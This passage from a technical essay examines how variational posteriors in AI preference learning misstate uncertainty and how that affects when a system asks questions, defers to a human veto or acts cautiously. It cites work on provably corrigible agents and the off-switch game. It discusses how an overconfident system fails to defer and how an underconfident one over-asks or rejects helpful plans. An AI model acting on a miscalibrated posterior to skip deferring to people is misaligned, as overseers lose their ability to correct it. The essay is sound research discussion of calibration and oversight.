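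- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet five shutdown criteria in every environment it considers. It gives safety rewards strict priority, so the agent consults the task reward only after satisfying them.

A fixed right of veto allows some mistaken vetoes, but it remains in place even when the variational fit is bad. This makes it the safer choice for plans that could do serious harm, because a system's overconfidence can't be detected from its own σ.

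### When the mean is enough

If utility is linear in the weights and the system cannot learn more before acting, it can ignore the width of the posterior, because the mean weights are enough to rank every option.

Even then, the mean weights have to be right, and after a softmax they depend on σ. In the earlier example, a contrast with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 gave objective 1 a mean weight of 0.78, so it was worthwhile to give up one point of objective 1 for five points of objective 2. If q had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead, the mean weight would be 0.87 and the system would reject the trade.

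Many systems fit a variance and then discard it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compares its own approach with a reimplementation of Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which gives each user a latent vector. The reimplementation draws this vector from a Gaussian during training but sets the variance to zero during evaluation "for consistency", so the reward then depends only on the mean.

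This is reasonable for their test, which measures how often the model picks the response the user preferred. But a deployed system would need the variance to decide when to ask a question. The median user in the Chatbot Arena part of their benchmark supplied only seven comparisons, so the uncertainty about each user should be large. Also, because VPL's decoder is a nonlinear neural network, the reward at the mean latent generally differs from the mean reward.

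### Several sets of weights for one person

*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* uses its posterior to choose both questions and actions. It assumes that a person switches between several weight vectors, called archetypes, and might put cost first on one occasion and safety first on another. The aim is to find a good design when each test is expensive. In each round, the method does the following:

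1. Fit a Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives predictions with error bars, to the results for each objective.
2. Update a mean-field posterior over each archetype's weights and how often it applies.
3. Test the design with the highest expected improvement, using the posterior means of the weights and proportions.
4. Ask the person to compare two tested designs, chosen for the information that the answer should provide.

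The expected information in an answer is the entropy of the overall prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions under individual draws. If half the draws give the first design a 90% chance of being chosen and half give it 10%, the expected information is 0.37 nats. If every draw gives it 50%, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the expected information is zero. The method combines two such scores, one for identifying the active archetype and one for refining its weights.

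The amount of information an answer provides is only a rough guide to its value, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer could change the decision. With σ = 1.41, learning t provides the same information whether its mean is 0.5 or 5. But learning t is worth 0.35 in the first case and less than 0.0001 in the second, where the plan is almost certainly good.

Overconfidence affects the decision to ask more than the choice of question. In the courier example, the correct variance for cost against speed is about 81 times the variance for safety against the other two, but under mean-field it is only 2.6 times as large. A method that picks the most uncertain contrast would still ask about cost against speed, if it asked anything.

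The researchers tested their method on two standard problems with six and eight objectives, and on a dataset of 10,000 simulated designs for a PET plastics plant. They measured regret, the difference in utility between the best possible design and the best one found. Their method's regret was 0.282, compared with 0.697 for a method that assumes a single utility function, though they don't say which problem these figures come from. When the simulated person had only one archetype, a single-utility method did best, as expected.

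In the plastics problem, the three archetypes applied 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The estimates settled close to these proportions, but the estimate for the smallest was slightly too low. If the archetypes represent different people, the method would then give the minority too little influence.

The supplement's "mixture-weight calibration" only compares the estimated proportions with the true ones, so it doesn't test the posterior's intervals. The decision makers were also simulated, with clearly separated archetypes. In the two standard problems, for example, each archetype put 80% of its weight on one group of objectives. Real preferences may overlap much more.

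Using posterior means in step 3 is also questionable, because the utility isn't linear in the weights. The method scores a design as −min(y₁/w₁, y₂/w₂, …), where lower values of y are better. Suppose an archetype's weights are equally likely to be (0.2, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.2). A design with y = (1, 1) has an average utility of −1.25, and one with y = (0.9, 5) has −2.81. At the mean weights of (0.5, 0.5), their utilities are −2 and −1.8, so the system would choose the second design, which is worse on average. The researchers describe using means as an efficient approximation, and the low regret suggests it worked well enough in their tests.

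### Fitting the posterior to the decision

Ordinary variational inference fits q without considering how anyone will use it. Loss-calibrated variational inference includes the decision in the objective. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, extend this approach from choices among a few classes to decisions on a continuous scale. For a decision h with a non-negative utility u(θ, h), where θ stands for the unknown parameters, they maximise

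ELBO + E_q[log u(θ, h)]

over both q and h. Up to a constant, this is a lower bound on the log of the expected utility.

The first test of loss calibration used the eight schools model, which estimates the effects of a treatment at eight schools. The loss function penalized overestimating an effect four times as heavily as underestimating it. Loss calibration cut the average loss by about 1% on the data used for fitting. In a second test, on how often 1,000 people listened to 100 musical artists, it cut losses on unseen data by 1–4%. Standard variational inference was roughly ten times faster.

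These gains are small, and the method doesn't improve the posterior's coverage. On the eight schools model, it slightly reduced the variances. Even a fully flexible q would not converge to the exact posterior, because the objective is highest when q is proportional to the exact posterior multiplied by u. This shifts q towards situations in which the chosen decision turns out well.

For example, the plan's benefit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so adding 10 to it makes the utility almost never negative. If the system decides to go ahead, the best q then has a mean benefit of 0.69 rather than 0.5. Adding 100 instead gives a mean of 0.52, although neither constant affects which decision is best. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues recommend setting the lowest possible utility to zero, which maximises the effect of the calibration.

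A loss-calibrated q is therefore meant for one decision. A system that also has to report its uncertainty or decide whether to ask a question should keep a separate posterior for those purposes.

### Cautious choices over sampled weights

When a system cannot ask and a mistake would be hard to undo, a cautious choice may be better. The system can draw weight vectors from the posterior, compute each option's utility under every draw, and rank the options by a low percentile instead of the mean. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used a loss for the eight schools data that penalises overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates, and the best estimate under that loss is the 20th percentile. Dynamic Preference Inference does almost the opposite when it picks the most favourable of its eight sampled weight vectors.

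Judging a plan by its 20th percentile benefit gives little protection against an overconfident posterior, because the percentile is computed from that posterior. For the plan with mean benefit 0.5, the correct 20th percentile is −0.69, so a cautious system would reject the plan. The mean-field estimate is 0.14, so a system using it would proceed under the same rule.

Too much caution is also a problem. In the three-candidate parcel example, the lowest possible utility is 0.56 for option A and 0.53 for option B. A system that compares worst cases would choose A even after the person had picked B twice, and no further choices would change its decision, because it ignores how improbable the unfavourable weights have become.

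### Asking too often

An underconfident system makes the opposite mistakes. Suppose it reports a standard deviation of 3 for the plan's benefit:

| Reported standard deviation | Value of learning t | Rationality needed for a veto to help | 20th percentile of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (mean-field) | 0.025 | 5.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.41 (correct) | 0.35 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 3.00 (too wide) | 0.96 | 0.11 | −2.02 |

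If asking a question lowers utility by 0.5, the underconfident system still asks it and loses 0.15 on average, because the answer raises utility by only 0.35. It also defers to people whose decisions are close to random, and under a cautious rule, it rejects plans that are very likely to help.

Making a robot deliberately underconfident to keep it deferential can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of the person's utility. Its average value to the person was highest when its stated uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced this value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

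Mean-field can cause both errors in the same system. In the courier example, it overstates the standard deviation for safety against the other objectives, at 0.26 instead of 0.16. If a plan's benefit depends on that contrast and has a mean of 0.2, learning the benefit is worth 0.008, but mean-field gives 0.034. A system that asks whenever the answer is worth more than 0.02 would then ask another question about safety, which earlier questions have already covered well. For a plan with the same mean benefit that depends on cost against speed, mean-field would undervalue the one question the customer has never answered.
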